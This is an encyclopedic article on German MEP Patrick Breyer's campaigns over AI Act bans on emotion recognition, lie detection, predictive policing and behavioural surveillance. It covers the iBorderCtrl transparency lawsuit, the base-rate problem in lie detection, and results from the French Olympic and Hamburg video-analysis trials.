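# Patrick Breyer on emotion recognition, predictive policing and other AI Act prohibitions

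## Who is Patrick Breyer, and which uses of AI did he want banned?

Patrick Breyer (born 1977) is a German jurist, civil liberties campaigner and Pirate Party politician who sat in the European Parliament from July 2019 to July 2024. During his term, the European Union wrote the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), its general law on artificial intelligence. Breyer wanted the Act to ban software that reads emotions or detects lies, cameras that flag unusual behaviour in public, programs that forecast crime, and systems that sort people by traits such as race or religion. His largest campaign on the Act was against facial recognition in public spaces, and he often raised these other practices alongside it. When Parliament held its final vote on the Act in March 2024, he concluded that it let governments use such technologies.

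### Career

Breyer was involved in disputes about state surveillance before he turned to AI. He wrote his doctoral thesis on telecommunications data retention, which means storing everyone's connection records in case the authorities later want them. He became a judge in the northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein in 2004 and helped found the German Pirate Party in 2006. In *About me / contact*, Breyer explains that the party's stance on privacy attracted him because it regarded government surveillance of people not suspected of a crime as a fundamentally unacceptable violation of their rights. He repeats this objection in his statements on AI, since most of the systems he opposed examine many people to pick out a few.

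He sat in the Schleswig-Holstein state parliament from 2012 to 2017. He helped to organise a successful constitutional complaint against German data retention. In a case he brought against the German state, the European Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that dynamic IP addresses, the changing numbers that internet providers assign to their customers, can count as personal data. He also sued for the release of documents about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project on lie detection at borders.

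Breyer was the only German Pirate in Brussels. He joined the Greens/European Free Alliance group (Greens/EFA) with three Czech Pirates and became a member of the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs. His biography lists the digital laws he helped to negotiate, including the Digital Services Act and the rules on terrorist content online, but not the AI Act. Sergey Lagodinsky followed the AI Act for Greens/EFA in the civil liberties committee, while Breyer, according to the European Pirates' *AI Act* (2023), led the group's campaign for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. He therefore worked on the Act mainly as a campaigner, and most of what he said about it survives in press releases and speeches, which are advocacy and usually short.

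He left Parliament in 2024. That August he told Armangau (2024), in *Euronews Digital Summer*, that he would keep fighting for digital rights alongside his work as a civil law judge. Since then he has campaigned mainly against "chat control", the critics' name for a proposed EU regulation on child sexual abuse material, which he says would permanently legalise the mass scanning of private messages. In September he reported on the negotiations in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (Breyer, 2026). On 1 December, the day before governments were due to vote, Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, publicised an open letter against the proposal from nearly 600 scientists. His website now lists its iBorderCtrl dossier under "archive".

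### How the AI Act works

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals for EU laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each adopt a position on the proposal. Their negotiators then work out a common text with the Commission in closed talks called a trilogue, and both Parliament and Council must approve the result.

This division of roles mattered to Breyer because the governments in the Council also run police forces and border controls. He told Armangau that during his term the major challenges to digital rights had come more from the Commission and national governments than from Parliament. Others who worked on the Act agreed. In *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*, Breyer quotes Svenja Hahn, who followed the Act for the liberal Renew group, as warning that the member states wanted these tools and that only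 Germany opposed them in the Council.

The Act sorts AI systems by their use, and the European Commission describes four levels of risk. The highest level consists of the practices that Article 5 prohibits, of which there have been nine since a 2026 amendment. The next is high-risk systems, which the Act permits subject to duties such as risk assessment, documentation, logging and human oversight. These include software that scores exams, filters job applications or examines visa applications. The third level carries disclosure duties. Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that chatbot users should know they are talking to a machine, and that people must be told when a permitted emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system assesses them. The Act sets no rules for the remaining systems, such as spam filters and most video games.

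Most of the dispute over Breyer's positions concerns which AI systems belong in the prohibited tier and which in the high-risk tier. Agencies may not use a prohibited system, but they may buy and use a high-risk one if they and the supplier fulfil their duties. The same technology can fall into either tier. For example, the Commission lists emotion recognition in workplaces and schools as a prohibited practice, and also includes emotion recognition in its list of high-risk systems.

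The AI Act took more than three years to become law. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, and the Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Negotiators reached a trilogue deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

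The AI Act's original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 in sensitive areas such as biometrics and border control, and from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act therefore does not ban the systems that Breyer wanted banned but that ended up in the high-risk tier, and most of the safeguards for them will not apply for another year.

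### Judging people without identifying them

Facial recognition, the best-known of the disputed technologies, is used to identify people. The Act calls this remote biometric identification. A system compares a person's face or other bodily data with a database, typically at a distance and without the person's active involvement. A standard example is a camera at a station entrance that checks every passer-by against a list of wanted people. The other practices on Breyer's list are used to judge people, and most of them work just as well if nobody learns those people's names.

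Emotion recognition, as defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, means inferring a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data. For example, a call centre uses it when it runs software on its employees' voices to check whether they sound friendly. A recital (a passage in the law's explanatory preamble), reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, counts happiness, anger, shame and contempt as emotions but excludes pain and tiredness, so a device that detects a drowsy driver is not covered. Detecting a smile is not covered either, unless the system infers a feeling from it. AI lie detection, software that claims to tell from a face or voice whether someone is truthful, counts as emotion recognition in so far as it infers an intention to deceive.

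Biometric categorisation sorts people into groups using their bodily data. A mild example is an advertising screen that estimates a viewer's sex and age to choose which advertisement to show. Software that guesses ethnic origin or sexual orientation from a photograph is another example, and few people defend it. The final definition excludes categorisation that is only an accessory to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons.

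The Act does not define predictive policing. The term covers software that forecasts who is likely to offend or where crime is likely to occur, such as a program that ranks people with a criminal record by their supposed risk of committing another burglary. Here the police often know whose data they are looking at, and the software adds a forecast about conduct that has not happened.

Behavioural surveillance is Breyer's own term for AI that analyses how people behave in public spaces and reports conduct it classifies as abnormal. The Act does not use the term. Such a system does not need a database of faces. In a station, for example, it might alert the guards when somebody lies down on the floor or stays on the platform while several trains leave.

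Even the strictest ban on remote biometric identification would leave all of these practices lawful, so Parliament had to write a separate prohibition for each one it wanted to stop.

### The votes of May and June 2023

Parliament did so in two steps. On 11 May 2023 its two lead committees, for the internal market and for civil liberties, voted on a draft position. The European Pirates reported 57 votes to 36, with 10 abstentions, for the ban on facial surveillance in public spaces, which means more than a third of the 103 members counted opposed it. The draft as a whole, including the ban, met far less opposition and passed by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release.

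Breyer called the committee vote "a historic breakthrough", but said the plenary still had to add the monitoring of behaviour in public to the list of bans.

The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The position did not ban behavioural surveillance, because the plenary had voted down the amendment to do so, which Breyer (2023) lists as a failed motion in *Historic vote*. On the other practices, Parliament went far beyond the Commission's proposal, which had not prohibited emotion recognition, biometric categorisation or predictive policing at all. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets out the scope of each new prohibition.

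- **Emotion recognition:** Parliament wanted to ban AI that infers emotions in four settings, namely law enforcement, border management, the workplace and education. The ban covered selling such systems as well as using them.
- **Biometric categorisation:** the ban applied to systems that sort people by sensitive or protected characteristics, or that infer those characteristics. It made an exception for approved therapies to which the patient has consented.
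- **Predictive policing:** Parliament wanted to ban AI that assesses the risk of a person or group offending, or predicts an offence, from profiling, personality traits, location or past criminal behaviour. Minor administrative offences counted too.
- **Facial recognition:** the position banned live identification in public spaces without the exceptions that the Commission had proposed for police. It allowed identification from recorded footage only with prior judicial authorisation, in connection with a serious crime. A further ban covered the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases.

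Parliament's definitions were also wider than the Commission's. Its definition of emotion recognition included inferring "thoughts" and "states of mind", which would have covered lie detection more clearly than "emotions or intentions" does. Parliament also added a category of "biometric-based data" for physical or behavioural signals that need not be distinctive enough to identify anyone, which could include a pulse rate or a nervous movement. The final Act dropped that category, but its definition of biometric data no longer requires that the data allow unique identification, which removes part of the difference between the two categories.

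Parliament's position was the strictest that any of the three institutions adopted, but it was not a general ban on emotion recognition. A shop or an advertiser could still have used it on customers. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) notes that Parliament classed emotion recognition outside the prohibited settings as high-risk. Law enforcement and border management were the two settings that mattered most for state power, and the ones where the governments in the Council had the most to lose from a ban.

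### What Breyer's record covers

Parltrack's *Activities of Patrick BREYER related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a page in a database of MEPs' work, lists ten committee amendments to the Act under his name, all dated 13 June 2022. All ten concern remote biometric identification, and none deals with emotion recognition, biometric categorisation or predictive policing. Nine rewrite or delete recitals. One of these replaces a long passage on permitted police uses with a one-sentence call to prohibit remote biometric identification. In another, he warns that searching stored footage would amount to a "surveillance time machine". The tenth amendment deletes the definition of "real-time" identification, in keeping with his view that both live and later searches should be banned.

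That count is limited evidence. Parltrack's list is incomplete, since it omits the plenary amendment on behavioural surveillance, and amendments by colleagues in his group may have made it unnecessary for him to table his own.

His public statements are a better guide to his priorities. He wrote at length about lie detection, for example in *EU-funded technology violates fundamental rights* (Breyer, 2021), an essay on iBorderCtrl published a day after the Commission proposed the AI Act. He made a specific demand about behavioural surveillance, argued for it and sought a vote.

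There is much less evidence of Breyer's position on biometric categorisation and predictive policing. In a May 2023 press release, the European Pirates welcomed the committee bans on categorisation and emotion recognition "as long advocated for by Pirate Party MEPs", but did not mention predictive policing, which the committees voted to ban the same day. Breyer's statement after the June plenary dealt only with facial and behavioural surveillance. At the event where Hahn spoke, other speakers called for bans on emotion and gender categorisation, polygraphs and behavioural analysis. Breyer, who was moderating, argued more generally that people who constantly feel watched cannot freely stand up for their rights.

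## Why does Breyer reject emotion recognition and AI lie detection?

Breyer does not believe software can detect from a face whether somebody is lying, and he expects nervous and tired people to suffer from its mistakes. He also objects that the EU paid to develop such software, kept much of the work secret and let the developers use research money to promote changes in the law. His case against emotion recognition is largely about lie detection at borders, since nearly all of these arguments come from his dispute over one project, iBorderCtrl. He has published much less about emotion recognition in shops, workplaces or schools.

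### The iBorderCtrl system

The EU gave iBorderCtrl, the Intelligent Portable Border Control System, 4.5 million euros from its research programme Horizon 2020. A consortium of companies and universities used the three-year grant, which began in September 2016, to develop a prototype. According to *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (2024), the consortium wanted to make crossings at the EU's external borders faster and the checks there more secure.

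*iBorderCtrl*, Patrick Breyer's dossier on the project of that name, describes a test that travellers would take before they set out. The traveller sits at home in front of a webcam and answers standard questions, such as their citizenship and reason for travel, while software measures 38 features, including blinks of the left eye and increases in facial redness. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, converts the measurements into a truthfulness score out of 100. The score is used in a risk assessment at the border, alongside other checks such as document analysis and face matching.

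The lie detector grew out of Silent Talker, a technology from Manchester Metropolitan University, which belonged to the consortium. Its inventors patented it and sell it through a company of the same name. Breyer reports that the developers do not know what the system treats as a sign of deception. They know which 38 features the software measures, because they chose them, but the network learns from examples how to combine the measurements. A traveller with a bad score could not find out what had caused it.

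The Commission defended iBorderCtrl as a research project that did not plan to use a working system. In a 2019 statement that Breyer quotes, it added that independent experts had assessed the proposal and that a technical review had confirmed the scientific assumptions, including the "statistical significance" of the lie detector. It did not release the evaluation. Even if the review was sound, statistical significance means only that a result is unlikely to be due to chance, and a test can meet that standard while misjudging many people. The EU's research agency later told the court that a project's methods need not be recognised in science to receive funding. This is a reasonable rule for exploratory research, but it means that the grant is not evidence that the method works.

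The two sides also disagreed about who took the test. Breyer says that the EU tried the technology on travellers, and the consortium did run pilots at land borders in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. The EU General Court's *Sentenza del Tribunale* (2021), the judgment in Breyer's lawsuit, reports the agency's claim that only border guards and project staff could take part. Breyer submitted web pages to show otherwise, and the court admitted them as evidence. It also noted that he did not allege any violation of the participants' rights. He was concerned about what would happen if border authorities adopted the system.

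### The lawsuit over the project's documents

On 5 November 2018, eight months before he entered Parliament, Breyer asked the Commission for the documents on the project's approval and those the consortium had produced since. The request went to the Research Executive Agency, which managed the grant. In January 2019 the agency released a few documents in part and withheld most of the others, including the ethics reports, the legal review and the progress reports. It argued that disclosure would harm the consortium's commercial interests. Breyer sued on 15 March 2019 (case T-158/19).

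EU law lets an agency withhold a document on commercial grounds unless an overriding public interest requires its release. The judges therefore had to decide which passages were commercially sensitive and whether the public interest outweighed that sensitivity. They did not rule on whether AI lie detection works or is lawful, since the case did not require it.

The only detailed account of the hearing on 5 February 2021 is a press release by Breyer, one of the parties, reprinted in Statewatch's *EU* (2021). It quotes the agency's lawyer as insisting that "democratic control of research funding is not necessary". According to the release, the presiding judge asked whether publication might calm the public debate and show that the agency had nothing to hide.

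The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, gave Breyer a partial victory on 15 December 2021. It held that the agency had wrongly ignored his request for the approval documents. It also rejected the agency's reason for withholding the file on the project's ethics adviser. The judges found that this file contained a CV and a letter accepting the job, not an assessment of the technology's ethics, as the agency had said. They divided most of the remaining material as follows.

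| Documents | Not protected as commercial information | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and legal reports | General discussion of the law and ethics of such technology | Analysis of iBorderCtrl itself |
| Technical reports | Border procedures and existing technology | The system's design and the consortium's know-how |
| Communication plans | Promotion to groups other than business partners | Strategy towards business partners |
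| Quality plan and progress reports | Nothing | Everything |

The court allowed the agency to withhold much of what Breyer most wanted to see. For example, one of the ethics reports examined false positives (truthful people whom the system classifies as liars) and the risk of stigmatising individuals and groups. The agency could keep the project-specific parts of that analysis secret. After the judgment it released many documents, with what Breyer calls considerable redactions. The court also ordered the agency to pay half of his costs.

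The judges agreed with Breyer that people should be able to hold an informed debate about whether such technologies are desirable and deserve public money. EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*, a statement by a network of digital rights groups, highlights this passage. But the judges also said that the debate could be based on the results the consortium had to publish anyway, so Breyer lost his public interest argument.

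He appealed in February 2022 (case C-135/22 P). By then he accepted that the withheld passages were commercially sensitive and argued only that the public interest outweighed this. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023. According to *Breyer Case*, a summary by the law firm DeBandt, the judges nevertheless corrected the General Court twice. They held that the right of EU institutions and governments to request information about a project is no substitute for public access. They also held that a consortium's duty to respect fundamental rights does not show that it has respected them, and so cannot justify refusing documents that would let the public check whether it has. The corrections did not change the result, because the General Court had included the reasoning they addressed only for completeness.

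Reports of the appeal ruling differed widely. Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret* presented it as a defeat for Breyer, as did *EU*, a statement by ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression organisation that supported him. Breyer's own press release was headlined *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*. That fairly describes the whole case, since the 2021 judgment led to disclosures, but the ruling he was announcing had gone against him.

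Patrick Breyer's earlier press release, *Transparency lawsuit against secret EU surveillance research*, is more accurate. It called the 2021 judgment a partial success and listed what could stay secret. In 2023 he drew three principles from the case: agencies may withhold only the "tools and technologies" developed in a project, results are not automatically trade secrets, and the public may have access to documents while research is still under way. The last two fit the 2021 judgment. The first overstates what agencies must disclose, since the judgment also protected the quality plan, the division of work among the partners and their business strategy. Breyer also claimed that the released documents prove everyone involved knew that using the lie detector would be illegal and unethical, but neither court found this.

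### Research money and lobbying

Breyer's charge of lobbying rests on text that the agency had blacked out in the copy of the project's communication plan it sent him. He removed the redactions and put the full version on his website. The EU General Court criticised him for not waiting for its decision but held that his conduct had no bearing on the case.

In the hidden passages, the consortium wrote that "a statutory legal basis will be required" to use the lie detector and other technologies at borders. To encourage such legal reforms, it planned activities aimed at Members of Parliament, the Commission and border authorities. It also hoped that iBorderCtrl would become the basis for applications in other fields and for other target groups.

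EU research contracts oblige consortia to publicise their results, so contact with politicians is not improper in itself. But a publicly funded consortium that plans to change the law so that its product can be used is doing more than publicising results, and the plan is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of the research as not aimed at deployment. Breyer's claim that the project "used part of its funding to lobby legislators" goes further than the passages he quotes, which describe an intention but do not show how much the consortium spent on lobbying or whether it persuaded anybody.

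He wants the EU to assess how each research aim would affect fundamental rights before it invites bids, and to exclude by law the development of technology for closer surveillance of citizens. ARTICLE 19 similarly wants a ban on designing and developing emotion recognition, as well as on selling and using it. iBorderCtrl does little to support the objection that nobody can find out whether a technology works without research, because the project apparently did not measure what its critics most wanted to know. Breyer reports that, after he put two parliamentary questions, the Commissioner for Home Affairs had to admit that the project had not evaluated its error rate, the share of people it classified as potential liars, or whether some groups fared worse than others.

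The wording of this admission is Breyer's. In February 2021 he complained that the Commission had not answered his questions about false accusations and discrimination, but by December he said it had made an admission. On either account, the Commission gave him no error rates. It nevertheless funded a follow-up project, TRESSPASS, which again tested ways to "assess the sincerity of the traveller".

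### Can software recognise a lie?

Breyer calls the technology "pseudo-scientific security hocus-pocus" and is convinced that it will not catch terrorists. He warns that this "suspicion-generator" could become a nightmare for anyone who is tired, nervous or under stress, and that such systems breed conformity. He also points out that German courts do not admit lie detectors as evidence, "precisely because they do not work". This comparison gives only limited support to the case against iBorderCtrl, which has to rest on evidence about reading faces. A conventional polygraph records signals such as pulse and sweating through sensors on the body, and a border guard deciding whom to question further needs less certainty than a criminal court.

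The developers, O’Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), published their own trial in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*. A computer-generated border guard interviewed 32 volunteers about a suitcase they had packed, and some of them lied. The system judged about three-quarters of the cases correctly. This would be a marked improvement on the original Silent Talker, whose accuracy *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) puts at 43–54%, no better than human judgement.

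But 32 people are too few to measure accuracy precisely. If a test judges 24 of them correctly, the usual margin of error puts its true accuracy anywhere between about 58% and 87%. The developers also trained and tested the system on the same small pool of volunteers, in one staged situation where a lie had no serious consequences. A real traveller may be telling the truth and still show fear of missing a flight or being refused entry. Breyer adds that the only published assessments came from the university that had developed the technology. Later work does not remove that concern. Khan, Crockett and colleagues (2021) tried another automated method in *Deception in the eyes of deceiver*, but three of the five researchers had also worked on the 2018 trial.

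A more basic problem is that a network may have no stable sign of lying to learn. Even *Unobtrusive deception detection*, a book chapter that introduces the field and its possible applications, states that liars do not show universal behaviour or physiological signals in all situations. Their behaviour and signals depend on how they lie, what is at stake, who holds power over whom and how the interviewer asks the questions. A network trained on one kind of interview may therefore learn signs that disappear in another.

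Emotion recognition has a similar problem. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on facial expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people smile when happy or scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that the way people express an emotion varies considerably between cultures, situations and individuals. The same facial movement can also go with different emotions. A scowl may mean anger or concentration, and measuring it more precisely with better cameras and larger networks doesn't show which.

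This evidence supports a narrower claim than Breyer's. Faces carry some information about feelings, so software that reads them can do better than guessing, and "pseudo-scientific" is too sweeping if it means there is nothing to detect. But the research does not support confidently judging a stranger's honesty from their face.

Newer systems may well do better in particular settings. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying*, published in May 2026, reports that AI working from facial expressions and head movements judged applicants much more accurately than human interviewers did. This counts against Breyer's position, because border guards without software rely on their own impressions of who looks nervous. But people are poor lie detectors, so a system can outperform them and still be unreliable, and job applicants who exaggerate their skills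 differ from travellers who hide the purpose of a journey. The paper also criticises some earlier work for relying on facial movements or emotions associated with inferred deception, rather than on deception itself. A system built this way can reproduce people's ideas of what a liar looks like.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when used to search a large population for something rare. In *The politics of deceptive borders*, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, to make this argument about iBorderCtrl. They concluded that its lie detection was very unlikely to work in practice.

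These figures are illustrative, not data from the project. Suppose that 100,000 travellers take the test, 100 of them lie, and the test is right 75% of the time for liars and truthful people alike. It flags 75 liars and a quarter of the 99,900 truthful travellers, or 24,975 people. Only about one in 334 of the 25,050 people flagged has lied, and the test misses 25 liars.

In general, if *p* is the share of liars among all travellers and *a* is the accuracy for both groups, the share of liars among the people flagged is

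*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

The result depends on how common lying is as well as on how good the test is, as two variations on the example show.

| Liars among 100,000 travellers | Accuracy | Liars flagged | Truthful people flagged | Share of flagged people who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 75 | 24,975 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 99% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 7,500 | 22,500 | 25% |

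With 100 liars, the test would have to be right 99.9% of the time for half of its alarms to be correct. No trial of iBorderCtrl came close to that accuracy. If many job applicants embellish their answers, a flag is much more likely to be correct among them than among travellers, who are nearly all honest, so the job-interview result does not transfer easily to borders.

A defender of the system could reply that the score was only one part of the risk assessment, and that a flag would lead to a few more questions, not to a refusal of entry. In the example, a flagged traveller is also three times as likely to be lying as a traveller picked at random, so the score contains some information. The harm from a false alarm then depends on how the guards respond to it. But they would have to question a quarter of all travellers again, which defeats the aim of faster crossings, and they may not give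 a neutral hearing to someone already shown on the screen as a suspected liar.

Breyer also says the software might misjudge people of colour, women, older people, children and people with disabilities more often than others. An average accuracy of 75% could hide such differences. For example, if a fifth of the truthful travellers in one group triggered an alarm and two-fifths in another, truthful travellers in the second group would face twice the risk of false suspicion. Breyer presents this as a possibility and has not shown that iBorderCtrl had this defect. A trial with 32 volunteers is far too small to confirm it or rule it out, since most of the groups he names would have had only a few members in it, if any.

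## What did he say about behavioural surveillance, predictive policing and biometric categorisation?

Breyer campaigned hard against behavioural surveillance, and his amendment to ban it failed in Parliament by 29 votes. He said very little about predictive policing or biometric categorisation, although he had negotiated for his group on a 2021 resolution that opposed crime prediction.

### The resolution of October 2021

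Parliament took a position on police use of AI well before it settled its position on the AI Act. On 6 October 2021 it adopted a resolution on AI in criminal law by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for permanent ban on facial recognition in public spaces* (2021). Breyer negotiated the text for Greens/EFA as the group's shadow rapporteur. Parliament used the resolution, which was not binding, to tell the Commission and the governments what it wanted, a few months after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

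The text, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), called for a permanent ban on the automated analysis or recognition of gait, voice and "other biometric and behavioural signals" in publicly accessible spaces. It also opposed police use of AI to identify likely offenders from historical data, past behaviour, group membership or location. Computer Weekly's *MEPs approve report opposing certain uses of AI by police* reports that the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) tried to replace this opposition with a call to use predictive policing with "the utmost caution". Parliament voted the change down.

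Breyer called Parliament's message "historic". In Greens/EFA's press release *European Parliament votes for ban on biometric mass surveillance*, he says that biometric mass surveillance wrongly reports many innocent people and disadvantages under-represented groups. He also warns of its "chilling effect" on society, which means that people avoid lawful conduct because they fear the consequences. The press release also mentions the call for a ban on predictive policing, but Breyer's comment does not.

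### The amendment of June 2023

Breyer later tried to write the passage on behavioural signals into the AI Act. On 7 June 2023, a week before the plenary vote, he and 61 other members tabled an addition to Article 5. According to Breyer's press release that day, the supporters came from the liberal, socialist, green and left groups. In *Amendment 1*, Breyer, Daly and colleagues (2023) proposed prohibiting the sale and use of AI for "detecting, monitoring or analysing the behaviour of natural persons or groups thereof" at a distance in publicly accessible spaces.

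The wording applied to companies as well as the police and contained no exceptions. It covered systems even if they did not identify anyone, use biometric data or look for anything abnormal. The justification attached to the amendment covered only systems that automatically alert the authorities to "abnormal behaviour". According to the justification, these systems teach people to conform, report countless law-abiding citizens, discriminate and do not help the police. It cited "studies and experience" for the claims about performance, but the only reference was an opinion article in *Le Monde*. It also cited the 2021 resolution, which is a weaker precedent than it may seem because the relevant passage lists features of a person, such as gait and voice, while the amendment also covered how groups behave.

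Wording this broad would have covered much more than alarms about odd conduct. The French system that Breyer opposed detects people who enter a closed area, walk against the permitted direction or fall to the ground. These are all plausibly behaviour, so the amendment would probably have banned the software even if its only purpose was to keep people off railway tracks or call an ambulance. Crowd counting is less clear, because a program that only counts people does not obviously analyse behaviour, although one that warns of a sudden rush towards an exit does. Fire detection would have remained lawful because the software detects flames rather than conduct.

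Parliament rejected the amendment on 14 June by 306 votes to 277, with 38 abstentions, as Breyer reported. Fifteen opponents could have reversed the result by changing sides. Breyer did not discuss the opponents' reasons in his press release. Computer Weekly reported that in the 2021 debate, the EPP member Tom Vandenkendelaere had argued that bans ignored the difficulties police officers face, and that Parliament should instead write rules under which they could use AI safely. Some members may also have voted against the amendment because it was so broad. It had no exception for safety, so somebody who distrusted alarms about "abnormal" people but wanted a station to detect dangerous crowding could not easily support it.

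### Do these systems make too many mistakes?

Breyer makes two objections to behavioural surveillance, usually together. He says that the systems make mistakes and discriminate, and that people will conform if they know a machine is monitoring them for abnormal behaviour. Better technology could partly fix the first problem, but greater accuracy would not stop people from conforming, so evidence about error rates bears only on the first objection.

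The figure Breyer used most often, a false alarm rate of up to 99%, comes from his case against facial surveillance and offers little evidence about software that analyses movement. He also misstated it in his plenary speech of 13 June 2023, published as *Artificial intelligence*, when he said that "up to 99% of citizens have been falsely reported as suspects". A false alarm rate is the share of alarms that are wrong, not the share of people whom the system flags.

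In his press release of 7 June, he said France and Hamburg were about to introduce behavioural surveillance. Both have since done so, so there is now some evidence from its use.

#### The French Olympic trial

France passed a law on 19 May 2023 that allowed software to analyse live images from security cameras and drones at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. The trial ran until 31 March 2025. The law prohibited facial recognition and any other use of biometric data. Transport operators had a reason to take part, since the national railway, SNCF, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them.

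The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), covers SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP, the Paris police and the city of Cannes. Results varied widely by type of event. The transport figures below are from the 2024 Olympics and the police figures from the Paralympics.

| Event | User | Alerts | False alerts | Share false |
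|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into a closed area | RATP | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| Crowding | RATP | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| Crowding | Paris police | 401 | 42 | 10% |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police | 21 | 0 | 0% |
| Abandoned object | RATP | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF | 270 | 168 | 62% |
| Fire | Paris police | 7 | 3 | 43% |

The software did worst on some of the tasks that sound most useful. Before the Games began, the Paris police gave up on detecting people who had fallen, because the software could not distinguish a person on the ground from any object of similar size. In Cannes it once identified the pavement as a fallen person. Only Cannes tested firearm detection. At the film festival in May 2024, the software raised alarms over outstretched arms and a person scratching their nose. By the Christmas market, the city had chosen better camera positions and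 adjusted the settings, and the software could recognise soldiers' rifles but still produced many false alarms.

Correct alerts were often of no use either. SNCF's software correctly found 102 unattended objects during the Olympics, but 81 were cleaning equipment. RATP received 2,085 alerts and judged 14 operationally relevant. A quarter of its alerts were false by the technical measure, but the share rises above 99% if it includes every alert that staff had no use for. That is close to the figure Breyer quoted for a different technology.

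The committee called the operational value of the trial limited but real. Few alerts led to action on the ground, and arrests were very rare. The committee attributed one intervention by the Paris police to the software, and four by SNCF during the Games. But these numbers understate what the software might do elsewhere, since the Olympic sites had so many police and volunteers that they would have noticed most incidents anyway. The committee saw a real benefit at Vaires-sur-Marne, where no patrols were permanently stationed on a large uninhabited island near the competition site.

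The figures are also incomplete, because users rarely checked how many events the software had missed. Some raised the alarm thresholds to spare their staff, which reduces false alarms but can hide real incidents.

One finding in the evaluation supports Breyer on discrimination. The software sometimes classified people who were sitting or standing still, notably homeless people, as abandoned objects. An operator would quickly see the mistake, but someone who lives in a station would be misclassified far more often than a commuter.

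The trial supports Breyer's claims that such systems produce many useless alarms and hardly help to arrest criminals, but it does not show that they are all equally unreliable. Arrests are also a poor measure of success for a railway that wants to keep people off the tracks. The committee concluded that the trial, as conducted, did not infringe civil liberties, but it called for close supervision to prevent misuse and discriminatory bias.

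In February 2025 a report by the Sénat, the French upper house, found these results too patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and noted that all the users praised it. An attempt to extend the trial through a transport security law failed in April 2025, when the Constitutional Council held that the extension was unrelated to the original bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) recalled in a later submission to the Council.

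A law of 20 March 2026 on the 2030 Winter Olympics then revived the trial until the end of 2027. According to an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the government's next security bill, RIPOST, proposed to continue it until the end of 2030. The bill would also have extended it from events to buildings and other places open to the public that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to safety, in some cases permanently. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August 2026, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026) reported. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) lists algorithmic video surveillance among the main measures adopted.

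#### Hamburg and other German cities

Hamburg began its trial in July 2023 with four cameras on Hansaplatz, a square near the main station, according to Euro Security's *Police work of the future* (2023). The software looks for movements such as kicks, punches and shoves. Aussiedlerbote's *Hamburg* reported that it found eleven incidents of interest to the police in three months, including a dangerous assault, and that the city's interior ministry said the software's added value could be "considered a given".

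Eleven incidents in three months do not establish that value. Judging the system would require knowing how many false alarms it raised, how many assaults it missed and how many of the eleven incidents officers would have noticed without it. The ministry is also responsible for the police force that wanted to expand the system, so it was not neutral. AlgorithmWatch's *AI-powered surveillance* reports that the system, which Mannheim used before Hamburg tested it, can confuse hugging with strangling.

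The technology has spread since then. An automatically generated entry in the OECD's incident database records its use on Hansaplatz and a second square, Hachmannplatz (*AI Surveillance Cameras Detect Violent Incidents in Hamburg*, 2025). Berlin followed in December 2025, when it amended its police law to allow AI to analyse behaviour, according to the Weizenbaum-Institut's *Stellungnahme zur Novellierung des Allgemeinen Sicherheits- und Ordnungsgesetzes Berlin*. Breyer was therefore right in 2023 that the plans of France and Hamburg were serious.

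### Would accurate systems make people conform?

In his speech of 13 June, Patrick Breyer said that automatic behavioural surveillance "destroys freedom, diversity, protest" and warned of a "dead, conformist consumer society of yes-sayers". He did not explain how this would happen. His reasoning is presumably that people have a reason to avoid standing out if they know that software reports unusual conduct but don't know exactly what it treats as unusual. They may stop loitering, sitting on the ground or joining a noisy group, all of which are lawful. A more accurate system would detect such conduct more reliably, and so might increase the pressure to conform.

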